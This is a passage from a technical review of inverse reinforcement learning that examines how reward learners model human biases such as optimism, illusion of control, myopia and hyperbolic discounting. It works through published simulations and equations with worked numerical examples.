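The theorem covers learners that allow every possible planner. Restricting the planners reduces the ambiguity. Later theorems, such as those in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024), address how much ambiguity remains.

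### Learning the bias from data

Shah and colleagues asked how little a learner could assume and still succeed. They trained a neural network to imitate the demonstrator's planner instead of specifying a bias. They assumed that a person plans the same way in similar environments. That assumption alone isn't enough to infer the rewards, because someone who consistently seeks the best outcome behaves exactly like someone with the opposite rewards who consistently seeks the worst. They therefore developed two algorithms, each of which adds a different assumption.

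Algorithm 1 assumes that the person's rewards are known for some tasks. It trains the network on those tasks to predict the person's behaviour from the rewards. It then keeps the network fixed and, for each remaining task, searches for rewards that would lead the network to predict what the person did.

Algorithm 2 needs no known rewards, but it assumes that the person is close to optimal. It first trains the network on simulated optimal behaviour and uses it to make an initial estimate of the person's rewards. It then adjusts the network and the estimated rewards together to fit the person's behaviour, so the network starts out rational and departs from rationality as needed.

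The demonstrators were simulated, and moved around grids of 14 by 14 squares, seven of which carried rewards or penalties. Each move had some chance of slipping sideways. Besides an optimal planner, there were five biased ones:

- The naive and sophisticated demonstrators discounted hyperbolically.
- The myopic one planned only a few steps ahead.
- The overconfident one thought the most likely result of a move was even likelier than it was, and so took risky routes past penalties.
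- The underconfident one made the opposite error and took long detours.

Each of the six also had a noisy version that chose actions with Boltzmann probabilities. The learners received 8,000 demonstrations, and Algorithm 1 also received the rewards for 7,000 of them. Shah and colleagues scored each learner by planning optimally for the rewards it had inferred and measuring how much true reward the resulting plan earned, as a percentage of the maximum.

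For comparison, they trained the same network to imitate an optimal planner or a Boltzmann planner, without letting it adapt to the demonstrator. They also tried an exact planner, which computes the values directly instead of using a network.

| Demonstrator | Network, assumes optimal | Network, assumes Boltzmann | Algorithm 1 | Algorithm 2 | Exact planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 87.3 | 73.9 | 86.9 | 88.5 | 98.1 |
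| Naive | 86.4 | 74.4 | 91.1 | 87.5 | 96.1 |
| Sophisticated | 87.5 | 77.1 | 91.8 | 87.9 | 96.7 |
| Myopic | 82.8 | 77.0 | 81.0 | 82.6 | 87.5 |
| Overconfident | 87.5 | 70.7 | 82.1 | 86.7 | 97.5 |
| Underconfident | 88.0 | 74.7 | 86.7 | 88.5 | 98.9 |
| Optimal, noisy | 8.5 | 90.7 | 91.4 | 91.3 | 8.7 |
| Naive, noisy | 52.8 | 77.3 | 98.5 | 75.8 | 47.7 |
| Sophisticated, noisy | 51.5 | 74.5 | 98.8 | 77.0 | 48.0 |
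| Myopic, noisy | 77.7 | 90.8 | 95.6 | 91.9 | 83.4 |
| Overconfident, noisy | 7.0 | 84.1 | 79.2 | 86.3 | 8.7 |
| Underconfident, noisy | 86.7 | 91.3 | 91.2 | 92.4 | 92.1 |

### The cost of an approximate planner

Across all twelve demonstrators, Algorithm 1 averaged 89.5% and Algorithm 2 averaged 86.4%, compared with 79.7% for the network that assumed Boltzmann planning and 67.0% for the one that assumed optimal planning. Learning the planner therefore worked better than assuming either kind of planning when the type of demonstrator was unknown.

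Most of that advantage came from the noisy demonstrators. For the five biased demonstrators without noise, the network that assumed optimal planning averaged 86.4%, Algorithm 1 averaged 86.5% and Algorithm 2 averaged 86.6%. The exact planner averaged 95.3%, although it did not account for their biases. So learning the bias raised the average by at most 0.2 points, while using a network instead of an exact calculation lowered it by about 9 points.

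The network loses accuracy because it must learn from examples how to update each square's value, and because it performs only ten rounds of updates. On a large grid with walls, ten rounds may be too few for information about a distant reward to reach the demonstrator's position. The resulting errors affect the inferred rewards no matter how well the network has learned the bias.

The task also meant that biases did little damage if they changed only the demonstrator's route. Shah and colleagues suggest that a demonstrator who eventually reaches the best square reveals where it is, so a machine can earn nearly the maximum reward by going there and staying. Biases would matter more in a task like Alice's, where the person ends up somewhere they didn't originally want to go.

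The exact planner did badly with most of the noisy demonstrators, falling to 8.7% for one whose only fault was random error. Its scores suggest that it allowed for little or no noise. The experiments did not include an exact planner that assumed Boltzmann noise, which would have been the fairest comparison. The claim that the loss from approximation outweighs the gain from learning therefore depends on the results for the noise-free demonstrators.

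Algorithm 1, which learned the bias, scored above 98% for the noisy hyperbolic discounters, more than 20 points better than the same network with a Boltzmann assumption. But it did worse than the Boltzmann network for the noisy overconfident demonstrator, and worse than the network that assumed optimal planning for the noise-free version. These two results matter for the illusion of control because overconfidence was the closest simulated bias to it. The overconfident demonstrator plans as if its moves worked more reliably than they do, whether or not the result is good.

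Shah and colleagues also ran Algorithm 2 without first training the network on optimal behaviour. Its average score fell from 86.4% to 2.6%, as we would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. This version was nevertheless the best at predicting demonstrators' actions on new grids with the same rewards but different walls. For the optimal demonstrator, it predicted 72% of actions correctly, compared with 64% for the full algorithm. A developer choosing between the two by predictive accuracy would therefore have picked the version that had learned almost nothing about the demonstrator's reward.

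Shah and colleagues conclude that, at least for the foreseeable future, learners need a middle ground between learning everything from data and having a bias specified by hand. A learner can start by assuming known human biases, then adjust those assumptions to fit the data. In their own experiments, which involved no real people, the learner started by assuming optimal planning instead. Algorithm 1 would be hard to use with a real person because it first needs thousands of demonstrations in tasks where the learner already knows what the person wants.

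## The four biases written as changes to one planning equation

A learner that starts from known human biases needs a formula for each one. Chan and colleagues get each formula by changing one part of the Bellman equation. In the standard equation, the value of an action is the average of $r + \gamma V(s')$ over the possible next states, weighted by their probabilities $P$.

Optimism and the illusion of control change the probabilities $P$. Duration neglect changes how the equation combines the next reward $r$ with the later value $V(s')$, and impatience changes the discounting. Each altered equation has a parameter that sets the strength of the bias, and solving the equation gives the policy of a simulated person with that bias.

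| Bias | Change to the equation | Value for no bias | Extremes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimism | Multiplies each probability by $e^{\omega(r+\gamma V)}$, then rescales | $\omega = 0$ | Sure of the best outcome as $\omega$ grows, and of the worst as it falls |
| Illusion of control | Raises each probability to the power $n$, then rescales | $n = 1$ | Sure of the likeliest outcome as $n$ grows; all possible outcomes equally likely at $n = 0$ |
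| "Extremal" | Replaces $r + \gamma V$ by the larger of $r$ and $(1-\alpha)r + \alpha V$ | None | Only the immediate reward counts at $\alpha = 0$, and only the highest reward at $\alpha = 1$ |
| Myopia (discount) | Lowers $\gamma$ | The true $\gamma$ | Only the immediate reward counts at $\gamma = 0$ |
| Myopia (horizon) | Looks only $h$ steps ahead | No limit on $h$ | Only the immediate reward counts at $h = 1$ |
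| Hyperbolic discounting | Replaces $r + \gamma V$ by $(r+V)/(1+kV)$ | $k = 0$, which removes all discounting | Later rewards count for less as $k$ grows |

Chan and colleagues also model loss aversion, by transforming $r$, and random error, by replacing the maximum over actions with an average that favours better actions. People with random error therefore allow for their own future mistakes when they plan. With a $\beta$ of 1, the student whose options were worth 3.4 and 2.7 values the evening in advance at 3.17 instead of 3.4. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) reuses the formulas for optimism, the extremal rule and a lowered $\gamma$, and adds Boltzmann noise to each.

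Chan and colleagues cite psychological research for these biases but don't check whether their formulas reproduce its findings. Small worked examples are enough to show where the formulas and findings differ.

### Two gambles that tell optimism from the illusion of control

In a gamble with two outcomes, optimism multiplies the odds of winning, $p/(1-p)$, by $e^{\omega\Delta}$, where $\Delta$ is how much better winning is than losing. The illusion of control raises the odds to the power $n$. An optimist therefore always overestimates the chance of winning, while a person with an $n$ above 1 overestimates the chance of whichever outcome is more likely.

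Suppose someone can choose between a certain reward of 7 and a 60% chance of 10, with nothing otherwise. The odds of winning are 1.5. An optimist with $\omega = 0.1$ multiplies them by $e^{0.1 \times 10}$, or 2.72, and believes the chance is 80%. A person with $n = 3$ cubes the odds and believes it is 77%. Both overvalue the gamble and take it, although its expected reward is only 6. The second offer is a certain 4 or a 30% chance of 10.

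| Offer | Gamble's true value | Value to the optimist ($\omega = 0.1$) | Value with an illusion of control ($n = 3$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 for certain, or a 60% chance of 10 | 6.0 | 8.0 (gambles) | 7.7 (gambles) |
| 4 for certain, or a 30% chance of 10 | 3.0 | 5.4 (gambles) | 0.7 (takes the 4) |

An observer can't tell the two people apart from their responses to the first offer, but can from the second, because winning is the less likely outcome there. To separate these biases, the observer should therefore include some gambles that people will probably lose.

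Suppose a learner knows what the certain rewards are worth but not the prize, and assumes that people's beliefs are accurate. It infers from the first choice that the prize is worth more than $7/0.6$, or 11.7. The optimist's second choice raises this lower bound to $4/0.3$, or 13.3. The other person's refusal implies a value below 13.3, so for that person the learner infers a value between 11.7 and 13.3. Both estimates are too high. The other person's choices are also consistent with accurate beliefs and a prize worth 12.5, so the learner could not detect its mistake from them.

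### Optimism that grows with the stakes

The optimism formula matches the definition of the bias in that the distortion depends on how good an outcome is. Like a higher learning rate for pleasant surprises than for unpleasant ones, the formula multiplies the odds of winning. But its multiplier grows exponentially with the prize, while the one produced by separate learning rates is the same for every prize.

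This makes the bias stronger when the stakes are higher. An optimist with $\omega = 0.1$ thinks that a 50% chance of winning 1 is a 52.5% chance, and that a 1% chance of winning 100 is a 99.6% chance. A designer who estimates $\omega$ from small decisions and applies it to large ones would simulate someone close to delusional. Multiplying every reward by ten doesn't change an accurate planner's choices, but it makes the optimist far more optimistic unless the designer also divides $\omega$ by ten.

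An optimistic household can spend less on insurance as the possible disaster gets worse, because its belief in the disaster shrinks faster than the loss grows. Suppose that a disaster has a 1% chance of happening, and that $\omega$ is 0.01 when the unit of reward is \$1,000. If the disaster would cost \$100,000, the household puts the chance at 0.37% and would pay up to \$370 for full cover. If it would cost \$300,000, the household puts the chance at 0.05% and would pay only about \$150. This drop in the estimated chance is hard to reconcile with the tendency to overestimate severe risks that Harris and colleagues found.

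Optimism can lead the learner to err in either direction. The student who overrated both chances of submitting by half led the learner to overestimate how much submitting matters. With an $\omega$ of 0.1 in the formula, the believed chance instead rises from 60% to 79% if the student works and from 30% to 51% if the student goes to bed. Because this student thinks the paper will probably turn out fine anyway, working now seems to add about 27 percentage points instead of 30, and the student works on 61% of evenings instead of 67%. The learner infers that submitting is worth about 9.1, when it is really worth 10.

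A constant $\omega$ also cannot represent optimism that fades with experience, because the planner distorts the true probabilities by the same rule however many outcomes the person has observed.

### Confidence in the likeliest outcome

The formula for the illusion of control works best for actions that usually succeed. Chan and colleagues use a grid in which a move goes in the intended direction 80% of the time and slips to each side 10% of the time. With $n = 3$, the simulated person thinks the move succeeds 99.6% of the time and slips to each side 0.2% of the time, so they would walk along the edge of a hole without worrying about falling in. This is a reasonable model of overconfidence, similar to the overconfident demonstrator that Shah and colleagues simulated.

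The formula is a poor model of the games of chance in which psychologists found the illusion. For example, a gambler may believe that throwing the dice personally raises the chance of winning from one in three to one in two. With $n = 3$, the formula instead lowers that chance to one in nine, so the gambler would refuse the bet. Only $n = 0$ gives one in two, and that value is supposed to represent the opposite extreme. The formula does even worse with Langer's lottery, where workers who picked their own tickets asked high prices for them. A person with $n = 3$ would treat a chance of one in 53 as about one in 140,000 and consider the ticket almost worthless.

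The answer also depends on how the designer lists the outcomes. For example, a bet might pay if a die shows a six. If the outcomes are "win" and "lose", then $n = 3$ lowers the chance of winning from 16.7% to 0.8%. If the outcomes are the six faces, all six probabilities are equal and the formula doesn't change them. The optimism formula avoids this problem because it multiplies the probabilities of equally good outcomes by the same factor, so listing them separately makes no difference.

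A more basic difficulty is that the formula never makes a useless action look useful. In Alloy and Abramson's experiment, a light might come on 75% of the time whether or not the student pressed the button. With $n = 3$, the student would believe that it comes on 96% of the time either way. The student would overestimate how often the light comes on, but would still think the button does nothing. For the same reason, the basketball fan would see no point in buying her lucky soda. The formula also gives the same result for a gambler who throws the dice and one who watches a croupier throw them, unless the designer sets a different $n$ for each.

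Values of $n$ below 1 fit some of the evidence better. With $n = 0.7$, a chance of 15% becomes 23% and a chance of 85% becomes 77%. Similarly, in Cobbs's experiments and in those that Gino and colleagues reported, people overestimated their control when it was low and underestimated it when it was high. But the formula leaves 0% unchanged, so it doesn't account for people thinking they had some control when they had none.

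A simple alternative comes closer to what Langer had in mind:

$$\tilde P(s'|s,a) = (1-c_a)\,P(s'|s,a) + c_a\,\mathbf{1}[s' = s^*]$$

Here $s^*$ is the outcome the person is trying to bring about, the last term is 1 for that outcome and 0 for all others, and $c_a$ is how far the person believes that action $a$ determines the outcome. If $c_a$ is 1/4 when the gambler throws and 0 when the croupier does, the gambler believes the chance of success is one in two on their own throws and one in three on the croupier's. A positive $c_a$ for buying the soda makes the fan buy it. This version can't represent people who underestimate their control, so a learner would need to combine it with an $n$ below 1 or something similar.

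### A maximum in place of a sum

Chan and colleagues base their extremal rule on the finding that people neglect duration and sometimes care only about the most intense part of an experience. The equation is

$$V(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)\,\max\big\{\,r,\ (1-\alpha)\,r + \alpha V(s')\,\big\}$$

At $\alpha = 1$, the extremal model neglects duration, since ten hours at 5 are worth 5, the same as one hour. But it has no term for the ending, so it covers only half of the peak-end rule. Suppose one evening reaches 9 and finishes at 1, while another stays at 6 throughout. The extremal person values them at 9 and 6 and chooses the first. Someone who follows the peak-end rule averages the peak and the end, which gives 5 and 6, and so chooses the second.

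When $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1, the formula gives late moments less weight, whereas the peak-end rule gives the last moment extra weight. Take $\alpha = 0.5$ and two experiences that contain the same two moments in a different order. If the 8 comes first and the 2 second, the formula gives 8 and the peak-end rule gives 5. If the 2 comes first, the formula gives $0.5 \times 2 + 0.5 \times 8$, or 5, and the peak-end rule gives 8. The formula scores the second order lower because each step before the peak multiplies the peak's contribution by $\alpha$. A lone reward $r$ after $t$ empty steps is therefore worth $\alpha^t r$, the same as for an ordinary planner with a discount factor of $\alpha$.

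The formula also misrepresents pain, because the peak-end rule needs the worst moment and the maximum of several negative rewards is the mildest. If the state after a medical procedure has a value of 0, the formula at $\alpha = 1$ takes the maximum of $-8$ and 0, which is 0, so the simulated patient would not object to any amount of pain. To represent a painful experience, the designer would have to replace the inner maximum with a minimum.

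The rule is also flawed as a model of peaks alone. Chan and colleagues say that a person with $\alpha = 1$ maximises the expected highest reward along the whole path. Gottipati and colleagues (2020) had proposed an equation of the same form for machines, in *Maximum Reward Formulation In Reinforcement Learning*. But Veviurko, Böhmer and de Weerdt (2024) show in *To the Max* that equations of this kind are exact only when nothing is random.

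In the paper's example, the first step always brings a reward of 6. The second step brings either 12 or 0 with equal chances under one policy, and either 9 or 7 with equal chances under the other. The highest reward averages 9 under the first policy, since it is either 12 or 6, and 8 under the second, so the first policy is better. But the equation averages the second step's rewards before comparing them with the first step's. That average is 6 under the first policy and 8 under the second, so the equation picks the second. Averaging first ignores the fact that the highest reward is still 6 when the second step brings 0.

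Veviurko and colleagues repair this by making the highest reward so far, $y$, part of the state. The same device gives a true peak-end planner. Without discounting, and with $y$ for the running peak, its equation for every step except the last is

$$V(s,y) = \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)\,V\big(s', \max(y, r)\big)$$

On the last step the planner receives $\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\max(y,r) + r\big)$, the average of the peak and the end, where $y$ is the highest earlier reward and $r$ is the final one. This takes more computation because the planner has to track the peak as well as the state, so 100 states and ten possible peaks make 1,000 combinations. The designer also has to specify when the experience ends.

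Such a planner can choose differently between the same options depending on the rewards it has already received, which a planner with an ordinary state cannot do. In Veviurko and colleagues' example, someone who cares only about the peak and has already received the 6 should choose the gamble on 12 or 0. Someone who reaches the same point with nothing so far should choose the gamble on 9 or 7, which averages 8, while the other averages 6. The two people have the same tastes and options, so a learner that looks only at the options would infer that at least one of them had made a random mistake.

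### Two kinds of short-sightedness

One of the two ways Chan and colleagues represent myopia is by lowering $\gamma$, which reduces the value of distant rewards. With a $\gamma$ of 0.99, a reward 20 steps away keeps 82% of its value, and with a $\gamma$ of 0.9 it keeps 12%. Discounting is still exponential, so the simulated person is impatient but never abandons a plan merely because time has passed.

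The alternative is a horizon of $h$ steps, within which all rewards count equally and beyond which nothing counts. A person with a fixed horizon can change their mind as rewards get closer. Suppose $h$ is 3 and the choice is between a reward of 5 two steps from now and a reward of 8 four steps from now. The person prefers the 5 because the 8 is beyond the horizon. One step later the 8 is within the horizon, and the person prefers to wait for it. Real people more often change in the opposite direction, planning to wait for the larger reward and then giving in as the smaller one approaches.

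*It will be worth it, in the end* models choices between outcomes spread over time, and reproduces human preference reversals by letting the horizon, the stretch of time a person attends to, move. In one example, a person chooses between bacon and carrots. When the meal is close, part of the benefit of the carrots lies beyond the horizon, so the person chooses bacon. When the meal is further off, the same mental effort covers all the benefits of both foods, and the person chooses carrots. A learner that models temptation with a horizon should therefore let the horizon depend on how far away the whole choice is.

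### A hyperbola that never reverses

For hyperbolic discounting, Chan and colleagues adapt an equation from Alexander and Brown (2010), in *Hyperbolically Discounted Temporal Difference Learning*:

$$V(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)\,\frac{r + V(s')}{1 + kV(s')}$$

Its attraction is that the planner needs only one value for each state. The equation that Evans and colleagues used for Alice and Beth also has to keep track of the delay. It is easy to work out what the shortcut does to a single reward $r$. On the step when it arrives, with nothing to follow, it is worth $r$. One empty step earlier it is worth $r/(1+kr)$, and the reciprocal of that is $1/r + k$. Each further empty step adds another $k$ to the reciprocal, so after $t$ empty steps the value is

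$$V = \frac{1}{1/r + kt} = \frac{r}{1 + krt}$$

This is Mazur's hyperbola when $r$ is 1. For any other reward, an extra $r$ appears in the denominator, and it removes the preference reversals that made hyperbolic discounting interesting. Postponing two rewards by the same time $T$ adds $kT$ to the reciprocal of each one's value, which leaves their order unchanged, so someone who plans with this equation never reverses a preference as the rewards draw near. Yet such reversals are common in everyday life and in the laboratory, as *In Search of the Preference Reversal Zone* notes.

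van Hasselt, Quan and colleagues (2019), in *General non-linear Bellman equations*, who discuss the same recursion, give the example of people who prefer \$1 now to \$2 in a week, but \$2 in 20 weeks to \$1 in 19. With $k = 2$ per week, Mazur's formula produces both choices and the recursion does not.

| Offer | Value under Mazur's formula | Value under the recursion |
|---|---|---|
| \$1 now | 1.000 | 1.000 |
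| \$2 in 1 week | 0.667 | 0.400 |
| \$1 in 19 weeks | 0.0256 | 0.0256 |
| \$2 in 20 weeks | 0.0488 | 0.0247 |

No other value of $k$ helps, because under the recursion a person waits for the \$2 at every date if $k$ is below 0.5 and at no date if $k$ is above 0.5.

The extra $r$ also makes the person discount large rewards more steeply than small ones, which is the reverse of the magnitude effect. With $k = 2$, \$1 loses half its value in half a week and \$2 in a quarter of a week. No sum of money 20 weeks away is worth more than 2.5 cents today. It is even harder to defend the result that a dollar today followed by a dollar next week is worth $(1+1)/(1+2)$, or 67 cents, so the person would pay to avoid the second dollar, or that a loss of \$1 next week is worth $-1/(1-2)$, or plus \$1.

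Most of the trouble comes from leaving out $\bar r$, the reward that the person expects from the current trial. Zarr, Alexander and Brown (2014), in *Discounting of reward sequences*, write the denominator as $1 + kV(s')/\bar r$. They explain that without $\bar r$ the discount rate would rise inappropriately with the size of the reward. For a single reward, $\bar r$ equals $r$ and the value becomes $r/(1+kt)$, which is Mazur's formula. Large and small rewards are then discounted at the same rate, so the equation still doesn't produce the magnitude effect.

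Restoring the term does not by itself bring back reversals. If the planner uses one $\bar r$ for both options, a common delay still adds the same amount to both reciprocals. Each option needs its own $\bar r$, so the simulated person must remember in every state which reward lies ahead.

The full equation has also had limited success in predicting people's choices. Zarr and colleagues asked 25 people, nearly all of them students, to choose between an imaginary sum now and later payments, which were either a single amount or three payments of \$1,000 spread over years. A model that discounts each payment separately and adds the results fitted the answers significantly better than the recursion did. However, the answers were noisy, and plain exponential discounting best fitted seven of the 25 people, more than any other single model.

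van Hasselt and colleagues prove that an ordinary exponential planner can imitate a hyperbolic one if the designer transforms the rewards suitably. Their result covers choices between a given immediate reward and a single later one. It cannot extend to the choice between 19 and 20 weeks, because an exponential planner never reverses a preference, whatever the rewards.

A better shortcut is to average several exponential discounters, as in Kurth-Nelson and Redish's *Temporal-Difference Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Representations* (2009). Suppose half of a person's valuation uses a daily discount factor of 0.5 and the other half uses 0.99. A reward one day away then has a weight of 0.745, so \$110 tomorrow is worth \$82 and the person takes \$100 now. For rewards 30 days away, the impatient half has almost no influence. Each further day multiplies the weight by about 0.99, so the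 person prefers \$110 on day 31 to \$100 on day 30. Each reward counts separately, as in the model that fitted Zarr and colleagues' data better, and a computer can calculate each half with an ordinary recursion, given the person's later choices. The designer then has to specify whether the person foresees the change of mind, which is the difference between Alice and Beth. Chan and colleagues' equation avoids that question only because the people it describes never change their minds.

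## What simulations show about modelling a bias rightly, roughly or not at all

A formula for a bias helps a reward learner only if it improves the estimate of what the person wants, and this is hard to check on real people. Experimenters cannot make a volunteer exactly as optimistic as a formula requires. They also don't know the volunteer's true reward function, and inferring it from behaviour or interviews would require assumptions about the same biases. Chan and colleagues therefore simulated people who plan with the altered equations. They knew each simulated person's bias and reward function, so they could measure how well a learner recovered the rewards.

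### Scoring the learner

The main experiment used 20 randomly generated problems, each with ten states and two actions. Three of the states carried rewards, each with four possible values, giving 64 candidate reward functions. The learner watched 3, 15 or 30 actions and applied Bayes' theorem exactly, so any errors came from the person's behaviour or the learner's model of the person, not from approximate calculation.

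Chan and colleagues scored the learner by its log loss, $-\ln P(\text{true reward})$, where $P$ is the probability that the learner gives to the true reward function after watching. Suppose a learner is inferring whether submitting a paper is worth 10 or 15 to the student. It starts with a probability of 50% for each value, so its log loss is 0.69. After seeing the student work for one night, it gives 15 a probability of 57%. Its log loss falls to 0.56 if 15 is correct and rises to 0.84 if 10 is correct. Log loss is 0 for a learner certain of the right answer and very high for one nearly certain of a wrong answer.

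The mutual information between rewards and behaviour is the average amount by which watching reduces the log loss, provided that the learner's model of the person is correct:

$$I(\theta;\text{behaviour}) = H(\theta) - H(\theta \mid \text{behaviour})$$

Here $\theta$ is the reward function, $H(\theta)$ is the average log loss before watching the person's behaviour, and $H(\theta \mid \text{behaviour})$ is the average log loss afterwards. If a person would behave the same way under every candidate reward function, the mutual information is zero.

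### Mistakes that reveal what people want

Every bias Chan and colleagues tried, except loss aversion, had at least one strength at which a learner with the correct model of it did better with a biased person than with a perfectly rational one. They had expected rational people to be the easiest to learn from.

In a small grid with two rewards and some holes, a biased person's choices can reveal more about the rewards than a rational person's. A rational person always walks around a hole to reach a distant reward of 4, whether a nearer reward is worth 0 or 1, so their path doesn't show which value the nearer reward has. A person who plans only five steps ahead goes for the nearer reward if it is worth 1 but not if it is worth 0. An optimist can also be informative, because they risk a fall to head for the larger reward where a rational person would back away from the hole whichever reward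 was larger.

The same thing happened in a simulation where a driver wants to move into a lane with two slower cars while keeping to a preferred speed. The four candidate reward functions differed only in how much the driver cared about speed. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged between the two cars under all four. Drivers who planned three or five steps ahead also merged there if they cared little about speed, but went off the road to overtake the front car if they cared enough about it.

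| Steps planned ahead | Log loss | Information gained | Typical probability given to the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 0.696 | 50% |
| 5 | 0.824 | 0.562 | 44% |
| 7 | 1.383 | 0.004 | 25% |

With four equally likely candidates, the log loss before watching is $\ln 4$, or 1.386, so the learner found out almost nothing from the drivers who planned seven steps ahead. The other two figures suggest what it learned from the other drivers. A learner that can only sort the four candidates into two pairs has a log loss of $\ln 2$, or 0.693. One that can recognise a single candidate but can't tell the other three apart averages $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3$, or 0.824. So the most short-sighted driver probably went off the road under two of the four reward functions, and the driver who planned five steps ahead under one of them.

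A second method, which estimates a single best reward function, gave a similar result. The cosine similarity between the estimated and true reward weights, which is 1 for a perfect match in direction, was 0.999, 0.940 and 0.350 for the three horizons. But this method began its search at the true weights, which partly explains the high scores. The simulation advanced in steps of a tenth of a second. If the drivers planned in the same steps, even the most far-sighted looked less than a second ahead, too short a horizon to represent a rational driver well.

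### How far the advantage goes

Chan and colleagues also proved that random error can be informative. A student who plans perfectly works through the night whenever submitting is worth more than about 7.4, so watching them can never show whether it is worth 10 or 15. A student with a $\beta$ of 1 works more often if it is worth 15, so watching enough evenings would reveal the value. The value matters when an assistant faces a decision the student never did, such as whether to give up 12 in reward to guarantee submission.

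The proof assumes that the learner knows the person's exact probabilities, and estimating those can take a lot of data. Suppose someone with a $\beta$ of 1 chooses between nothing and a reward that is worth either 5 or 6. They take the reward 99.3% of the time if it is worth 5 and 99.8% if it is worth 6. If the reward is worth 5, the learner needs to observe about 1,200 choices on average to favour 5 over 6 by 20 to 1.

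The results for specific biases also depend on bias strengths that few people are likely to have. With 30 observed actions, the most informative bias was optimism with an $\omega$ of 3.16. Falling into a hole in the grid carries a penalty of 10. At this level of optimism, the penalty alone makes an optimist underestimate the odds of a fall by a factor of about 50 trillion, and so ignore holes altogether.

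The "illusion of control" with $n = 0.1$ ranked second, but this setting reverses the human bias. At that value, a person believes that an 80% chance of success is about 53%, and so sees little connection between the action's most likely effect and the outcome. The experiment is therefore no evidence that a real illusion of control makes people easier to understand.

Chan and colleagues suggest that people could be trained to demonstrate tasks short-sightedly on purpose, so that robots learn more from them. They did not test this with people. This approach would also require knowing how short-sighted the demonstrators had become, since the advantage depends on an accurate model of the bias.

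### The cost of ignoring a bias

In a further experiment, the learner treated every biased person as merely noisy, with a $\beta$ of 10. This raised the log loss by far more than the differences between correctly modelled biases. In some cases the log loss was worse than the prior's, so the learner would have done better without observing the person. For example, with the student who overrates both chances of submitting by half, the log loss of a learner that treats the student's beliefs as accurate rises from 0.69 to more than 9 after a hundred evenings.

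Log loss penalises confident mistakes heavily, which partly explains why this result is so bad. Shah and colleagues instead scored their exact planner by the reward it earned. It did well despite ignoring the biases of noise-free demonstrators, because a machine can be wrong about how much a destination is worth and still go to the right one. Ignoring a bias does the most harm when the machine has to weigh the misjudged reward against something the person never had to consider.

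Modelling a bias approximately often removed much of the damage caused by ignoring it. In many cases, a learner given the right type of bias but the wrong strength had a much lower log loss than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality. Even confusing the two kinds of short-sightedness, a limited horizon and a low $\gamma$, was better than ignoring short-sightedness.

The earlier example of the optimistic student shows why. The student works on about 89% of evenings, and the learner chooses the value of submitting that reproduces this frequency.

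| What the learner assumes about the student's beliefs | Inferred value of submitting (true value 10) |
|---|---|
| Too low by a quarter | 20 |
| Accurate | 15 |
| Too high by a quarter | 12 |
| Too high by half (correct) | 10 |
| Too high by two thirds | 9 |

A correction of half the right size removes more than half of the error, and one that is somewhat too large still helps, but a correction in the wrong direction doubles the error. Psychologists have found that the direction of the bias varies for both optimism about rare disasters and people's sense of control, so the designer can't rely on looking up the type of bias and guessing its strength.

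### One noise parameter for every bias

A designer who doesn't know the type of bias could at least estimate how noisy the person is. Ghosal and colleagues tested this in 2022 with simulated people on a grid of coloured squares, where each colour carried an unknown reward. The learner first watched the person pursue four known reward functions and estimated $\beta$. It then used this estimate to infer a new reward function from five demonstrations. They compared this learner with one that always set $\beta$ to 1 and one that had a perfect model of the bias.

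Fitting $\beta$ helped with short-sightedness and the extremal bias, in which the human attends to the highest reward instead of the sum. It didn't help with optimism, and the learner did worse as optimism or pessimism grew stronger.

Short-sightedness can resemble noise because it shrinks the differences between options. Suppose two rewards are both two steps away and a person discounts them with $\gamma = 0.5$ instead of 0.9. Each reward then counts for 0.25 of its amount instead of 0.81, so the difference between them shrinks to 31% of what it should be, whatever their sizes. A person with accurate discounting and a $\beta$ 31% as large would make the same choices, so a $\beta$ fitted on one task remains correct on the next. The match is only approximate when the rewards are at different distances.

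Optimism has no such equivalent. An optimist with an $\omega$ of 0.1 and a $\beta$ of 1 values a 60% chance of 10 at 8 instead of 6. If the alternative is a certain 5, the optimist acts on a difference of 3 when the real difference is 1, so the fitted $\beta$ is 3. If the alternative is a certain 7, the optimist usually takes the worse option, which no positive $\beta$ can produce, so the best fit is 0.

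Ghosal and colleagues found the same problem in their grids. The fitted $\beta$ varied little between reward functions when people were short-sighted, and more when they were optimistic. With strong optimism, no combination of $\beta$ and reward function reproduced the person's behaviour well. The behaviour of people with a $\gamma$ of 0.1 was easy to fit, but nearly every candidate reward function fitted it equally well, so the learner couldn't tell which was right.

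If the designer has to guess $\beta$, a low guess is safer. Suppose a student has a $\beta$ of 1 and submitting is worth 10 to them, but one evening they go to bed by mistake. The learner is estimating whether submitting is worth 10 or 5. With the correct $\beta$, this lapse favours the wrong value by 2 to 1. A learner that assumes a $\beta$ of 5 treats the lapse as deliberate, and the odds for the wrong value rise to 33 to 1. A learner that assumes a $\beta$ of 0.2 barely updates its estimate, so it learns slowly but doesn't become overconfident.

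A low $\beta$ also has a drawback, which Horter and colleagues point out for ratings. If the learner lowers $\beta$ for every answer given in a situation that tends to produce bias, it gives less weight even to the answers of people who avoided the bias.

### How accurate the model has to be

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that tiny errors in the model of a person can ruin the inferred reward. This matters because no such model will be exactly right. They measured the model's error by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the model gives every action its true probability and grows as its probabilities move further from the true ones.

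Their theorem covers actions that vary continuously, such as turning a steering wheel. For any model and any record of behaviour, there is a possible person who differs from the model as little as we like in every state, but for whom the squared error in the inferred rewards is more than half the largest possible.

Suppose a driver turns the wheel by exactly 12.3 degrees, which, under the model, suggests that the driver wants to go to the airport. The driver is actually going home and behaves as the model predicts, except that on the way home the driver favours angles very close to 12.3 degrees. This range of angles is so narrow that the model's probabilities are almost perfect overall, but the one recorded action falls inside it.

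Hong and colleagues consider such people unlikely, because the peculiarity has to coincide with the data. They proved a more encouraging result for people whose behaviour changes smoothly with their rewards. Roughly, as a reward increases, an action that has become less attractive must not become more attractive again. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert\tilde\theta - \theta^*\rVert^2\big] \le \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_s\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^* \,\Vert\, \tilde\pi)\big]$$

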